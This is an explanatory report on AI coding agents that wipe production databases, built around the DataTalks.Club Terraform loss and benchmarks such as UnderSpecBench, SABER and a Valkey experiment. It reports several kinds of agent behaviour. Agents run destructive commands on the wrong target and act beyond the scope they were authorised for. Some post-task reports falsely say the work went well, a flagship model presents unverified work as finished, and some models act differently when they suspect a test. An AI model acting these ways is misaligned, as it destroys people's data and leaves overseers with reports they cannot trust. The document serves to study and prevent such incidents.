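HashiCorp's *terraform destroy command* notes that people will typically not want to destroy long-lived production resources and will mostly use the command on temporary development systems. But the command works the same way on both, and people can run it without naming an environment. By default, Terraform keeps its state file in the project folder, so the file exists only on the computer where somebody last ran Terraform. HashiCorp's *State* recommends storing it remotely, partly because a local file can get lost.

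### Three resources and two state files

The programmer buys a new laptop and copies her configuration to it, but forgets the state file. When she runs `terraform plan`, Terraform proposes to create all three resources, although they already exist and the shop is taking orders. Terraform doesn't search the hosting company for a network or database that resembles the description, so without a state file it treats everything in the description as new.

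If she applies the plan, she gets a second set of resources and a new state file that lists only those:

| Name in the description | Original state file | State file on the new laptop |
|---|---|---|
| `network` | net-101 | net-201 |
| `server` | srv-102 | srv-202 |
| `database` | db-103 (40,000 orders) | db-203 (empty) |

At this point, `terraform destroy` is the right way to clean up. It deletes the three duplicates and can't affect the live shop, which isn't in the new file.

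But suppose she first replaces the new state file in the project folder with the original from her old laptop. With her description and login unchanged, the same command now deletes the network, the server and the database with 40,000 orders. It leaves the duplicates running because the original file predates them and doesn't list them.

She could preview the deletion with `terraform plan -destroy`, but the preview would be easy to misread. With either file, it lists one network, one server and one database under the same names, and only details such as the identifiers show which set would be deleted.

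### Two sites on one setup

Alexey Grigorev lost a production system this way in February 2026. He founded DataTalks.Club, a community that offers free courses in data engineering and machine learning, and he teaches Terraform himself. His own account is *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, and he added details in a later interview, Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*

Grigorev was moving the website of a new project, AI Shipping Labs, to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He already ran the DataTalks.Club course platform there and managed it with Terraform. Claude Code advised him to keep the new site separate. He added it to the existing setup anyway, so that both could share a private network and a bastion host, the secured server administrators use to enter that network. He estimated this would save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

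On Thursday evening, February 26, he let the agent run `plan` and `apply` on a new laptop. He expected five or six new resources, but the plan listed about a hundred. Because he had turned off permission checks, the agent was already creating them when he saw the number. He stopped it and asked what was going on. The state file was on his old computer, but he had assumed it was in S3, Amazon's file storage service, where the new laptop could have read it.

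Some resources were now duplicated, so Grigorev asked the agent to identify the duplicates with the AWS command-line tool and delete only those. In the interview, he adds that he told it the rest was production and asked to see the list first. While the agent was deleting, he archived the Terraform folder on the old computer, including the state file, and copied the archive to the laptop. He pointed the agent to the archive so it could compare the new resources with the old ones.

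Grigorev mistakenly thought the clean-up was finished. The agent unpacked the archive into its working folder, and he didn't notice that the old state file had replaced the new one. When the agent had trouble deleting some of the duplicates one by one, it said it would run `terraform destroy` instead, since Terraform had created these resources and could remove them more cleanly.

That argument was reasonable for the state file the agent had started with. Grigorev found it logical and let the command run. At about 11 p.m., it deleted the course platform's database, private network, server cluster, load balancers and bastion host. His account implies that the restored file was older than the duplicate resources the agent was trying to clean up. If so, the command couldn't have removed them.

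The setup mistake on the new laptop explains only the duplicates, although *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) traces the loss to it. Terraform couldn't have destroyed the course platform while the state file was missing, because it had no record of the platform. The platform became vulnerable when the file was restored in the middle of a clean-up.

Grigorev had told the agent which system was production, and for a time it apparently deleted only duplicates. That information didn't help when the agent ran `terraform destroy`, because the command takes its targets from the state file, whatever the user has said in the conversation. The agent would have had to recognize that unpacking the archive had changed what the command would delete.

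The sequence of events is known only from Grigorev's own account, since he published no transcript. He also words the agent's reason for the final command differently in his written account and in the interview. In the first, the reason is that `destroy` would be "cleaner and simpler", and in the second, it is that deleting resources one at a time was boring. He is probably paraphrasing from memory in at least one of them. However, the order of events is the same in both, and he had little to gain from saying that he ignored good advice and approved the destructive command. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots* reports that the command wiped both sites, but Grigorev describes only the loss of the course platform.

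### The recovery and what it cost

The database held two and a half years of homework, projects and leaderboard entries. Grigorev wasn't worried at first, because AWS made a snapshot every night at 2 a.m. But the snapshots were deleted along with the database, as PocketOS's backups were with the volume. AWS's event log still listed the latest snapshot, but clicking on it opened nothing.

Around midnight, Grigorev upgraded to an AWS support plan that promised a reply within an hour and added about 10% to his bill. Support answered in about 40 minutes and found a snapshot that he could not see. After a long phone call, the support engineer passed the case to an internal team. The snapshot appeared in Grigorev's account 24 hours after the deletion, and he rebuilt the database from it. The table of course answers alone had 1,943,200 rows.

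If AWS had restored the snapshot from 2 a.m. on February 26, the database would have lacked the work students submitted in the 21 hours before the deletion. Grigorev reports nothing missing. He writes that without the snapshot, the records of older courses would have been lost permanently.

He made most of his changes while waiting for AWS. They would have helped at different points that night:

| Change | Likely effect on February 26 |
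|---|---|
| State file stored in S3 | No duplicates, because the new laptop would have found the existing resources |
| Grigorev reviews each plan and runs Terraform himself | He would have seen the hundred resources before creating any |
| Deletion protection for the database, in Terraform and in AWS | Terraform would have rejected the command |
| Separate Terraform project for the new site | No reason to bring the course platform's state file into the task |
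| Nightly export of the data to S3, with old versions kept | Recovery without the hidden snapshot |
| Nightly test of the backup | A recently restored copy, ready to start |

Each night, a program builds a test database from the latest backup, which takes 20 to 30 minutes. Another program counts the rows in a table to check that the database works, then stops the database so that Grigorev pays only for storage. The previous night's copy is then deleted automatically.

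Grigorev doesn't give the size of his AWS bill, but if it was more than $100 a month, the support plan alone now costs him more than sharing the network had saved him.

He didn't fully remove the agent's access to production. In his written account, he was considering separate AWS accounts for the development and production versions of AI Shipping Labs. By the time of the interview, he had kept everything in one account to avoid extra work for one person, though he says he would use separate accounts if he had a team. Someone with sufficient access can still switch off the deletion protection from the command line. He says he accepts the remaining risk.

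### Why small teams go without staging

Grigorev had a development environment, where he tested new code before releasing it to production by hand. The two environments had separate databases, but Terraform managed both through one state file. He could therefore test a new page safely, but he had nowhere to test a change to the network or the servers. HashiCorp advises users in *terraform plan command* to break very large configurations into smaller ones that they can apply independently, which would also give each part its own state file.

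A full staging tier copies the infrastructure as well as the code, and small teams have several reasons not to build one.

One reason teams go without a staging tier is money. In *Staging is a trap* (2022), the software engineer Cipriani writes that staging takes money, people and time, and more of each the more closely it copies production. A large company can spread the expense over many developers, while a one-person project pays for a second set of servers that stand idle most of the week. *Mitigating Configuration Differences Between Development and Production Environments* (Nazário, Bonifácio and Pinto, 2025) reports interviews with 17 people who work with such environments, each at a different company. Seven of them mentioned controlling spending.

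Maintaining a staging environment can cost more than its servers. Whenever the programmer changes the live shop, she has to make the same change in staging, or her tests will stop predicting what happens to customers. Terraform can automate much of this, but somebody has to write and maintain the configuration. Six of the 17 people in Nazário and colleagues' study still configured their environments by hand, and one said this was because the team lacked the knowledge. The study recruited people whose companies were using or adopting infrastructure automation, so manual configuration is probably more common elsewhere.

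A programmer who tests with thirty invented orders won't discover that a page takes a minute to load with 40,000, so the obvious way to make staging realistic is to copy the live database. The copy contains customers' names and addresses, which more people and more agents can read in staging. Masking them takes work that the programmer has to repeat with every new copy.

Larger organizations struggle with this too. *2025 State of the Database Landscape* (2025), a survey by the database tool vendor Redgate, found that 54% of organizations used full copies of production databases for development and testing, and 14% had no method for handling the sensitive data in them. The most common complaint about test data, from 31%, was that it was hard to keep up to date.

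Some teams decide against staging on principle. The software company Squeaky has only its developers' laptops and production, and every change merged into the main version of the code goes live immediately. Its developers say in a post featured in Changelog's *Why we don't use a staging environment* that this helps them release faster and with fewer problems in production. That is plausible for changes to code, because a team can replace a bad release with the previous one. The argument is weaker for changes to infrastructure, because reinstalling the previous release doesn't restore a deleted database.

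### No reliable count

No sound survey from 2025 or 2026 establishes how many teams lack a staging tier. The available studies measure related things:

- *CIDR* (2026), a dataset of industrial source code, has an identifiable deployment pipeline (an automated route for releasing code) in 30.7% of its repositories and no automated tests in 73.7%. But a pipeline may lead straight to production, and a team without one may copy its code to staging by hand.
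- A survey by Tricentis, which sells testing software, found that 60% of organizations release untested code, as Lagonsin (2026) reports in *Untested code deployed by 60% as AI speeds development*. Its 2,501 respondents all worked at organizations with more than 150 employees, so it leaves out the small teams most likely to have no staging. Untested code can also pass through a staging system that nobody looks at.
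- Redgate's 2026 survey puts the adoption of automated release practices for databases at 45%, but a team can have staging without them.

The interviews by Nazário and colleagues can't provide an estimate either, because they included only 17 people and took place between August 2021 and January 2023, before coding agents were in wide use.

### Trial and error on the live system

Infrastructure work usually takes several rounds of trial and error, so agents need an environment where they can make mistakes. *SWE-InfraBench* (2026), a benchmark for code that sets up cloud systems, therefore includes tests in which agents can revise their work over several turns in response to error messages and test results.

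A Terraform plan doesn't replace trial runs in staging, because it lists changes without carrying them out. Suppose a tea shop's agent has to move the database to a larger machine. The first attempt fails because the login lacks a permission, and the second because the hosting company doesn't offer that size in the region. The third works but restarts the database mid-afternoon, and a fourth corrects a network setting the move broke. If the agent makes these attempts in staging, the programmer can schedule the working version for the night, and customers avoid the afternoon restart and the broken setting.

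In this example, the programmer and the agent both know that the database is in production, so a warning that it is live would add no information. The agent is experimenting there because it has nowhere else to do it.

An interrupted `apply` can also create only part of what was planned, and somebody then has to delete the leftovers without touching the working systems beside them. Grigorev's database survived the failed attempt but was lost in the clean-up. On a separate staging system, deleting everything and starting again would have been sensible.

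Grigorev told Rootly that he learned to run servers by experimenting in staging. A colleague at an earlier job gave him access because breaking staging would be "no big deal", then moved Grigorev's working version to production. An agent doesn't remember earlier sessions, so it may need a staging environment for failed attempts every time.

The problem is likely to be worst for people who build an app with an agent and have never run a server. *ProdPilot* (Khalid, Asif and colleagues, 2026) lists typical faults in such projects, including passwords in the code and missing release pipelines. These faults cause no trouble on the developer's own computer, so they all appear at once on the first real server. If the project has no staging environment, that server is the live one, and the agent starts debugging there.

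Much of that debugging may be avoidable. Khalid and colleagues built a tool that checks projects against 50 rules before release. For 44 of the rules, it can make the repair from a fixed template or with values already in the project, without using a model to write the fix. Those 44 rules accounted for 93.5% of the violations the tool found in 499 real repositories. The automatic repairs didn't always work in tests on sample projects, but checking the files beforehand still catches some failures before they reach the live server. It wouldn't have caught Grigorev's missing state file, because the problem was with his laptop, not the code.

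## How agents judge which environment they are in

Even if the tea shop has a proper staging system, an agent asked to "clean up staging" has to work out whether it is connected to that system. The agent has only the conversation, the project's files and the output of its own commands to go on, whereas a person might remember opening the live database an hour ago.

### Cues in the names, the data and the request

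| Cue | Why it usually helps | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Variable name | `TEST_DATABASE_URL` normally holds a test address | Anyone can store the live address in it |
| Hostname | `shop-staging` normally leads to staging | A server can change its role and keep its name |
| Branch name | Code on a branch called `staging` normally runs there | The branch determines the code, not the database |
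| User's wording | "Clean up staging" shows what the user wants to change | It doesn't show where the session is connected |
| Row count | Thirty orders suggest test data, and 40,000 suggest a live shop | A copy of production is just as large, and a new live shop is small |
| Recent activity | An order from a minute ago suggests real customers | Automated tests place orders too, and a live shop may get none at 4 a.m. |

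Branch names can be misleading because switching branches doesn't usually change the .env file. Teams usually tell Git to ignore that file to keep its passwords out of the shared code. If a programmer puts the live system's address in the file and then switches to the `staging` branch, Git replaces the code but leaves the address as it was. A hostname can also become inaccurate during a release. Some teams prepare a new version on a spare set of servers and then send all visitors there, so a server named `shop-staging` can become the live one within seconds.

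People assign names, which can go out of date when the system behind them changes. Row counts and recent orders come from the data itself, so they can't go out of date in the same way, but they need interpreting because an emptied production database looks just like a new test database. The strongest check combines both kinds of evidence, as Replit's does when it has the user look in the database for an order that has just appeared on the live site.

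Sometimes a command doesn't show which environment it will act on, as when `kubectl` uses a saved context. *Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (2026) describes an agent that could inspect a production cluster through a saved context, but only after a manual context switch. The agent couldn't restart anything or run commands inside the database, so confusing the environments would have led to a wrong diagnosis rather than a deletion.

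Agents rely heavily on the user's wording. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code harmless tasks with and without a sentence stating what it was authorized to do. It went beyond the task in 17.1% of runs without the sentence and in none with it. Removing the sentence also raised the rate by 12 to 17 percentage points on every model that the researchers could compare across products. They suspect that an agent given such a sentence matches its actions to the text instead of working out the boundaries itself. If so, writing "staging only" in a request is worthwhile, but it won't help an agent that mistakes production for staging.

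### Four different errors

People often say that an agent "thought it was in staging", but this can describe several errors, and different checks would expose them:

| Error | A check that could expose it in time |
|---|---|
| Never asking which system this is | Any question about the target |
| Inferring the environment from the task | Looking up the address of the current connection |
| Trusting a wrong label | Comparing the label with recent data |
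| Knowing it is production but misjudging the command | Trying the command on a disposable copy |

An agent can act on the wrong target without asking, even when the user has named the right one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a case from the company's internal use. A user authorized GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's flagship model, to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software) by name. The agent didn't find those names where it looked, so it chose three other machines without asking, killed running processes on them and removed working copies of code. It later acknowledged that unsaved work on one of them might be gone. This account is a summary written by an automated monitor.

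It is more natural for an agent to infer the environment from its task. To an agent on a staging job, everything it comes across looks like part of staging, which is how the PocketOS agent later explained its deletion. The kind of work can also suggest an environment. *The Agentic Blast Radius* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that a developer named Bruno Lemos lost a production database when GPT-5.6 Sol ran "destructive integration tests" unprompted. Such tests normally belong in development, but this secondhand account doesn't show whether the agent considered which environment it was in.

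An agent that checks can still read a label that is false, or one that is true but describes something else, like Replit's `REPLIT_ENVIRONMENT`. Standing instructions can also contain false labels. The tea shop's CLAUDE.md might say "the database in .env is a test copy", which was true until the first customer signed up. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that Claude Code and Codex can follow an outdated instruction file when the code contradicts it. Those agents were adding features to programs, not managing databases, but an outdated line about a database could plausibly mislead them in the same way.

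Knowing the environment doesn't help if the agent misjudges the command, as the agent at Wisp apparently did when it described a destructive comparison as read-only. Chen, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *MongoBench*, argue that tests of database agents overlook the ability to predict what a command will do. The usual tests check whether a query is valid and whether the final answer is right, so an agent can pass them without knowing what its query will do. MongoBench gives a model some documents and a search filter for the database MongoDB, and asks which documents the filter will match. Each of its 300 questions combines three or four known pitfalls. The queries only read data, but MongoDB's delete commands use the same kind of filter, so a model that misjudges the filter in a delete command deletes the wrong documents.

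These errors are often impossible to tell apart afterwards, as in the Supabase reset.

### UnderSpecBench

The most detailed measurements of how agents choose a target come from UnderSpecBench, a benchmark that Ji and colleagues published in July 2026. It has 69 families of routine infrastructure tasks, such as deleting old branches, clearing a build cache or rolling back a staging release. The researchers based each family on a documented incident, a known security flaw or the documented behavior of a tool.

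Within a family, the environment and the correct action stay the same, and only the wording of the request changes. It varies in three ways:

- Intent has four levels. The clearest states the action in full, while the others remove context and add hints of production.
- Target also has four levels, from a full and unique name to a phrase such as "the old one" that fits several objects.
- Blast radius has two levels. The request places the work either on something contained or on a shared or production system.

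This gives 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 wordings for each family and 2,208 requests in total. In the tea shop, the request with the clearest target might be "delete the branch `tmp/gift-test`", and the one with the vaguest might be "delete the old one" when three branches are old.

Each agent worked in an isolated container with confirmations turned off. It used real versions of lightweight programs, such as Git, and simulated versions of heavier ones, such as `kubectl`. A scoring program then compared the environment before and after the run and checked a log of the agent's actions, without using the agent's own account of its work.

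The program checked whether the agent in each run carried out the intended action on the intended object, whether it acted on any other object, and whether it went beyond the necessary scope, for instance with a command that was too broad. A run was a safe success only if the agent carried out the intended action and did neither of the other two things. Ji and colleagues call a run an overstep if the agent acted on another object, exceeded the scope, or did both.

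They tested five combinations of agent program and model, including OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, with three different models:

| Agent and model | Acted | Safe success | Overstepped | Overstepped, as a share of runs that acted | Asked a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 19.8% | 27.9% | 58% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 25.3% | 32.2% | 56% | 10.5% |
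| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 36.8% | 46.3% | 56% | 1.7% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 21.4% | 27.0% | 56% | 44.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 15.5% | 32.6% | 68% | 31.8% |

Agents violated at least one boundary in 27.0 to 46.3% of all runs in the benchmark. The abstract gives a higher range, 55.8 to 67.8%, because it counts only the runs in which the agent acted. Claude Code overstepped a boundary in 27.0% of all its runs and succeeded safely in 21.4%, so it acted in 48.4% of runs and overstepped in 55.8% of those. In the other half of its runs, it changed nothing that the scoring program counted and usually asked a question instead.

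### What changed the agents' behavior

Wording that mentioned a shared or production system made almost no difference. Agents acted in 65.5% of the runs worded as contained and 64.0% of those worded as shared or production. Of the runs in which agents acted, 42.4% and 43.0%, respectively, were safe successes.

The pooled figures somewhat understate the agents' caution, because DeepSeek-v4 counts for more in them and acted about equally often with both wordings. Three of the other four combinations acted 3 to 5 percentage points less often when the request mentioned a shared or production system. When all five count equally, the rate falls from 58.0% to 55.9% with that mention, which is still a small response to a warning that other people depend on the system.

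The vagueness of the target mattered far more. From the clearest level to the vaguest, safe successes fell from 67.9% to 8.6% of the runs in which agents acted, and wrong-target actions rose from 9.6% to 75.1%. At the vaguest level, several objects fit the description, so an agent that acted could only guess. It is more worrying that agents still acted in 59.5% of those runs, compared with 70.9% at the clearest level. Multiplying the two rates shows that wrong-target actions rose from about 7% of all runs to about 45%.

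Vague intent did less harm, probably because an agent can often guess what to do with an object once it knows which object is meant. Safe successes fell from 50.9% to 29.4% of the runs in which the agent acted.

Agents also asked more questions as the target became vaguer, but mentioning production prompted few extra ones. It raised the share of Claude Code runs with a question from 42.0% to 47.1%. Ji and colleagues' explanation is that a missing target suggests an obvious question, such as which of three branches the user means, while danger alone does not. This helps explain why an agent may never ask about the environment when a request seems complete, even if it could be using the wrong database.

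How often a model asks a question also depends on the agent program it runs in. Codex-5.1-mini asked a question in 31.8% of runs in OpenAI's Codex program but only 10.5% in OpenCode, where it more often stopped after producing a plan or a trial run. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex gives the model a more obvious way to ask.

### Limits of the benchmark

UnderSpecBench doesn't show whether agents can recognize a production system, because it varied only the wording of requests. The files and services were the same whether or not a request mentioned production. An agent that inspected them before acting would have found the same evidence both times, so acting equally often wasn't necessarily careless. Agents acted less often at the vaguer levels of intent, which also contained hints of production, but those levels removed context too, so the results can't separate the two effects.

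Confirmations were off, so nobody could stop a wrong command. Ji and colleagues therefore describe the results as a stress test of unsupervised agents, not a forecast of how often incidents will happen. The scoring also accepts only one correct action per task, so it may have marked down a few defensible alternatives. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are small models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released much stronger ones.

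### Varying the environment itself

A later experiment did vary the system the agent worked on. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, stored a fictional shop's production and staging data in nine database systems. In one task, the user complained that staging was full of leftover test data and asked the agent to clean it up. Four small models each received this request in three wordings, three times per wording, for a total of 36 runs per system with the default permissions.

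In 21 of the 36 runs on the database system Valkey, the agent permanently destroyed protected production data. This didn't happen in any run on the other eight database systems. A second request, to reset staging completely, produced the same result.

Valkey keeps its data in numbered databases, and every connection starts in database 0. The researchers had put production there and staging in database 1. They had also told the agent so. To clean up staging, an agent had to send `SELECT 1` first and then empty the database. In 38 runs of the two staging tasks, it wiped data without switching:

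- In 23 runs the agent used `FLUSHDB`, which empties the current database. This destroyed production only because the connection had started there.
- In 15 runs it used `FLUSHALL`, which empties every database on the server. Switching to staging first would have made no difference.

The agents that used `FLUSHDB` had the right command and a correct description of the layout, but they didn't use the description to check which database their session was in. On the shop's SQL databases, the session didn't open inside the production data, so the same mistake would have failed. The agents that used `FLUSHALL` chose a command that was too broad whichever database they were in.

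The models' unfamiliarity with Valkey probably contributed. They completed only about a quarter of ordinary tasks on it, and some sent it SQL commands, which it doesn't support. The nine systems also differ in many ways besides where a connection starts. A cleaner test, which nobody has published, would keep Valkey and swap the two databases, so that a careless `FLUSHDB` emptied staging instead.

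In another of the researchers' tasks, the user announced a code freeze and asked how many production orders were canceled. The agents changed nothing in any of the 612 runs. They did better than the Replit agent, but a request to count orders gives an agent little reason to change them.

### Tests with stronger models

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS deletion. Each of its 716 tasks was set in a realistic project folder with code, configuration and Git history. In one of the three groups of tasks, the request is reasonable, but a README file, a code comment or a setting indicates that carrying it out would be unsafe. The paper gives the example of a database reset, which is routine in development but catastrophic in production. To act safely, the agent has to find the warning without a hint from the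 user.

This is close to the ability that UnderSpecBench left out. Even the best model had a harmful safety violation rate of more than 54%. But this figure also covers the other two groups of tasks, in which the project contains hidden malicious instructions or the agent has to choose between safe and risky methods, so it doesn't show how often a model overlooked signs of production. The scoring also counts a dangerous recommendation as a violation, even if the agent never ran the command.

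It isn't clear how much a stronger model helps. Kaya and colleagues point out that the rates in SABER changed little as model size rose from 9 billion to 397 billion parameters. OpenAI, however, found that the larger models in its GPT-5.6 family were better at leaving a user's changes and data intact. The flagship, Sol, scored 0.83 out of 1, the smaller Terra 0.81 and the smallest, Luna, 0.73. When the model also had to complete the task correctly, Sol scored 0.44, Terra 0.37 and Luna 0.32. Sol was no improvement on the older GPT-5.5, which scored 0.88 on the first measure and 0.44 on the second. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions in realistic browsing and workplace tests. Neither of OpenAI's tests measures whether a model can tell production from development.

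### What an agent's explanation is worth

After an agent deletes data, users often ask it why, and its answer can become the accepted account. Tom's Guide took the headline *'I guessed instead of verifying'* from the PocketOS agent's reply. A log of the agent's commands can show whether it verified anything, but may not include what it guessed.

An agent's explanation of its error helps show what went wrong only if the agent would have explained a different error differently. Suppose one agent wrongly concludes that a volume belongs to staging, another never considers the environment, and both delete a production volume. When the user tells them what they destroyed and demands a reason, both can write "I guessed instead of verifying", because that sentence fits the outcome and the user's anger in either case. However sincere it sounds, it can't show which error occurred.

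Text that the agent wrote before the damage, like the first note at Wisp, is better evidence. Many models also write out their reasoning before they act. OpenAI found that a monitor that could read this reasoning detected misbehavior substantially better than one that saw only actions and final answers. GPT-5.6 Sol often described planned deletions explicitly in its reasoning. The reasoning isn't a complete record either. In some cases the monitor missed, Sol's reasoning included a plan to be open about a failure, but its final answer could still present unverified work as finished.

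An agent's report written right after a task, before any accusation, can still be wrong about the environment. In at least three of Kaya and colleagues' runs on Valkey, the agent reported that it had emptied database 1, the staging database, when the command had run in production. These reports are some evidence that the agent mistook the production database for staging. Anyone who used them to decide what to restore would have restored the wrong data.

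In that experiment, agents wrote 616 reports after damaging something, and most mentioned the damage. The researchers found 26 reports, about 4%, that missed or denied it, though they reread only those that their scoring program had flagged. A bigger problem was that agents wrote no report in another 123 damaging runs, nearly always because they had used up their allowed number of steps. The researchers advise operators to compare the database before and after a run instead of relying on the agent's account.

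Experiments are a better way to find out which cues influence an agent than asking it. A tester can run the same task many times, change one cue and see whether the agent's actions change. UnderSpecBench did this with the wording of requests, and its agents took nearly the same actions whether or not the request mentioned production.

### Taking a real system for a test

A model may also mistake a real system for an exercise. OpenAI warns in its system card that careless behavior may result from "models mistakenly believing they are only in a toy environment". The company checks the model's reasoning for this belief, which it treats as part of the model's broader habit of thinking about how somebody will grade or monitor its work. GPT-5.6 Sol showed this habit more often than GPT-5.5 on a set of alignment tests, but the habit was very rare in simulations of ordinary use. OpenAI doesn't link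 it to any particular deletion.

During a benchmark, an agent in a container with simulated services may recognize that it is being tested. It may then act more freely than it would on a real server, or more carefully because it expects to be graded. Either would make the measured error rates a less reliable guide to what happens on live systems.

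## How much of the data loss comes from the setup

Asking how much of the data loss comes from the setup can mean asking who should apologize or pay, or asking how many losses teams would prevent by changing the credentials, permissions, tools and backups around the same model. The documented cases help more with the second question, although they don't give a split like "70% setup, 30% model".

### Three conditions for a loss

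An agent causes a lasting loss of production data only when three conditions hold. Its session has access that can destroy the data, it sends a command that does so, and nobody has a working backup. The probability of a loss in a session is therefore a product:

```
P(loss) = P(access)
        × P(destructive command, given access)
        × P(no working backup, given the other two)
```

Suppose a company runs 10,000 agent sessions a year. (All the numbers in this example are invented.) In 30% of them, or 3,000, the agent can reach production. In 1% of those, or 30, it sends a command that destroys live data. In 20% of those, there is no working backup, so the company has six lasting losses. The company could change the result in several ways:

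| Change | Calculation | Lasting losses |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10,000 × 0.3 × 0.01 × 0.2 | 6 |
| No session can reach production | 10,000 × 0 × 0.01 × 0.2 | 0 |
| The model never sends a destructive command | 10,000 × 0.3 × 0 × 0.2 | 0 |
| Every database has a working backup | 10,000 × 0.3 × 0.01 × 0 | 0 |
| Half as many sessions have access | 10,000 × 0.15 × 0.01 × 0.2 | 3 |
| The model errs half as often | 10,000 × 0.3 × 0.005 × 0.2 | 3 |

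Each of the six losses required both the agent's access and a model error, so removing either would have prevented all six. It would therefore be correct to attribute 100% of the losses to the setup and also 100% to the model, since shares of blame don't have to add up to 100%.

If the company makes the shares add up to 100% by giving each of the three conditions a third of the blame, the shares will depend on how many conditions it lists. Adding a fourth, such as a user who approves the command without reading it, would cut each share to a quarter, although the accidents are the same.

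It is more useful to compare how much work each change would take. Halving access and halving the error rate would each prevent three losses, so the company should start with whichever is easier. The tea shop's programmer can't retrain the model, but she can take the live password off her laptop this afternoon.

The formula uses "given" because the conditions tend to occur together. A team that leaves live passwords in project folders may also be one that never tests its backups. Even if only 20% of all the company's databases lack a working backup, the example gives 15 losses instead of six if half of the databases that agents wipe lack one.

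### Six cases and three remedies

The table below addresses the same question for the real cases. "Separate credentials" means that the agent's session had no login or token that could change production. A "more careful model" uses the information it had or could have looked up before running the command. An "independent backup" is a recent copy that the same command couldn't delete and that the owner knew how to restore.

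| Case | Separate credentials | A more careful model | An independent backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, the contacts app | Only with a second database | Yes, by obeying the freeze | Little change, since Replit's own history worked |
| DataTalks.Club | Only with a separate cloud account for the new site | Yes, by checking which state file was in place | A quicker recovery |
| PocketOS | Yes | Yes, by looking up the volume | Most of the two-day gap avoided |
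| Wisp | Yes | Yes, by knowing what the option did | Recovery up to the latest copy |
| The 87 tables | Yes | Probably, by heeding the warning | Recovery up to the latest copy |
| The Supabase reset | Only if the agent had worked on a copy | Yes, by knowing what the option did | Some help, since the developer recovered most of the content |

Separate credentials would have prevented three of the six deletions. In the other three, the owner would also have had to change how the project worked. For example, the Supabase developer had connected the agent to the live database to repair it, and a read-only login would have prevented the repair as well as the deletion. A different setup could therefore have prevented all six deletions, or three if we count only those that needed no larger change.

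A more careful model would have prevented five of the incidents and probably the sixth, but this result relies on hindsight. "Yes" means that the agent could have found the relevant fact, for example in Prisma's documentation, whether or not any existing model would reliably have looked for it.

A backup would not have prevented any of the deletions. Most or all of the data came back in at least four of the six cases, so under a strict reading of the formula, most cases were not lasting losses. But the owners at Replit, PocketOS and DataTalks.Club recovered their data from copies they had believed were gone or couldn't reach themselves. Those copies count as backups under the formula, although the owners couldn't rely on them.

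Six cases are too few for a firm percentage. Even in a random sample, three out of six would be compatible with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 88%. These cases are also not a random sample, since each became known because an agent destroyed live data. All six therefore had to involve both access and a destructive command. To learn which condition matters more, researchers would also need records of sessions in which an agent had the same access and no data was lost.

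The 87-table case is also the least well documented. Separate credentials would have prevented at least two, and possibly all, of the other five cases.

The database that Bruno Lemos lost to GPT-5.6 Sol's integration tests doesn't fit the table. The tests needed a working login, but it's unclear from the reports where the agent got it, so we can only guess whether separate credentials would have helped.

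### Cyera's 188 cases

The largest collection of incidents comes from Cyera, a company that sells data-security products. Halamish and Tokarev (2026), in *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, started with 7,246 public reports of AI incidents from September 2023 to May 2026, drawn from the AI Incident Database, OECD trackers, the security press and online discussions. Claude Opus 4.7 cleaned and grouped the records, and people then reviewed them. This left 344 verified cases relevant to businesses, and in 188 of those an AI system did damage without any attacker.

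The categories are these:

| Category | Cases |
|---|---|
| Weak access control, or an agent getting around its limits | 59 |
| Exposure of data or secrets | 22 |
| Real-world damage | 137 |
| – of which deletion of data or code | 65 |
| – of which service disruption | 30 |
| – of which hidden corruption | 23 |
| – of which financial harm | 19 |

The three main categories add up to 218, not 188. Some cases may belong to more than one category, but Halamish and Tokarev don't explain the difference. Their chart also shows 69 deletions and 10 cases of financial harm, while their text reports 65 and 19. Deletion was the most common kind of damage despite these discrepancies, but the exact figures are a poor basis for further calculation.

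The collection has no category for confusion between environments. The 65 deletions include the PocketOS incident, but also one in which an agent deleted large parts of a Windows system drive after a user left it alone for about 40 minutes. That user had no test drive the agent could have mistaken for the real one. Some mix-ups may also be counted as service disruptions, a category that includes robotaxis stopping in the street. So an agent or its user could have mistaken production for a test system in most of the 65 deletions or in only a handful.

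Halamish and Tokarev attribute the data loss mainly to the setup. They write that in almost all the deletions, a coding agent could run commands or change a code repository and didn't have to get approval before a destructive step. They therefore call this damage the easiest to prevent, and estimate that requiring approval would stop most of it.

That is probably too optimistic. If users caught dangerous commands as rarely as Anthropic's testers did, requiring approval would have prevented about nine of the 65 deletions. Users might well do better if the harness asked only about deletions and the data was their own, but Grigorev approved the command that destroyed his course platform.

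They also advise companies to limit an agent's authority to that of its user. This would help where a company gives an agent its own powerful account, but it would not have helped at Wisp or DataTalks.Club, where the agent used access its user already had.

Halamish and Tokarev found 27 cases from January through November 2025 and a sharp increase from December. They attribute the rise to the freedom companies gave agents, not to any new model. But losses also grow with the number of sessions. A company that runs ten times as many sessions should expect ten times the losses, even if its permissions and model stay the same. People may also be more likely to post about their own deletions after a few famous ones. The collection can't separate these explanations because it doesn't measure permissions, sessions or willingness to report.

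### Why public reports give no rate

Calculating a rate of data loss requires the number of losses and the number of sessions in which a loss could have happened. Public collections include only some of the losses and don't count the sessions. The 65 deletions would be a rate of 6.5 per million sessions if they came from ten million sessions, or 0.065 per million if they came from a billion.

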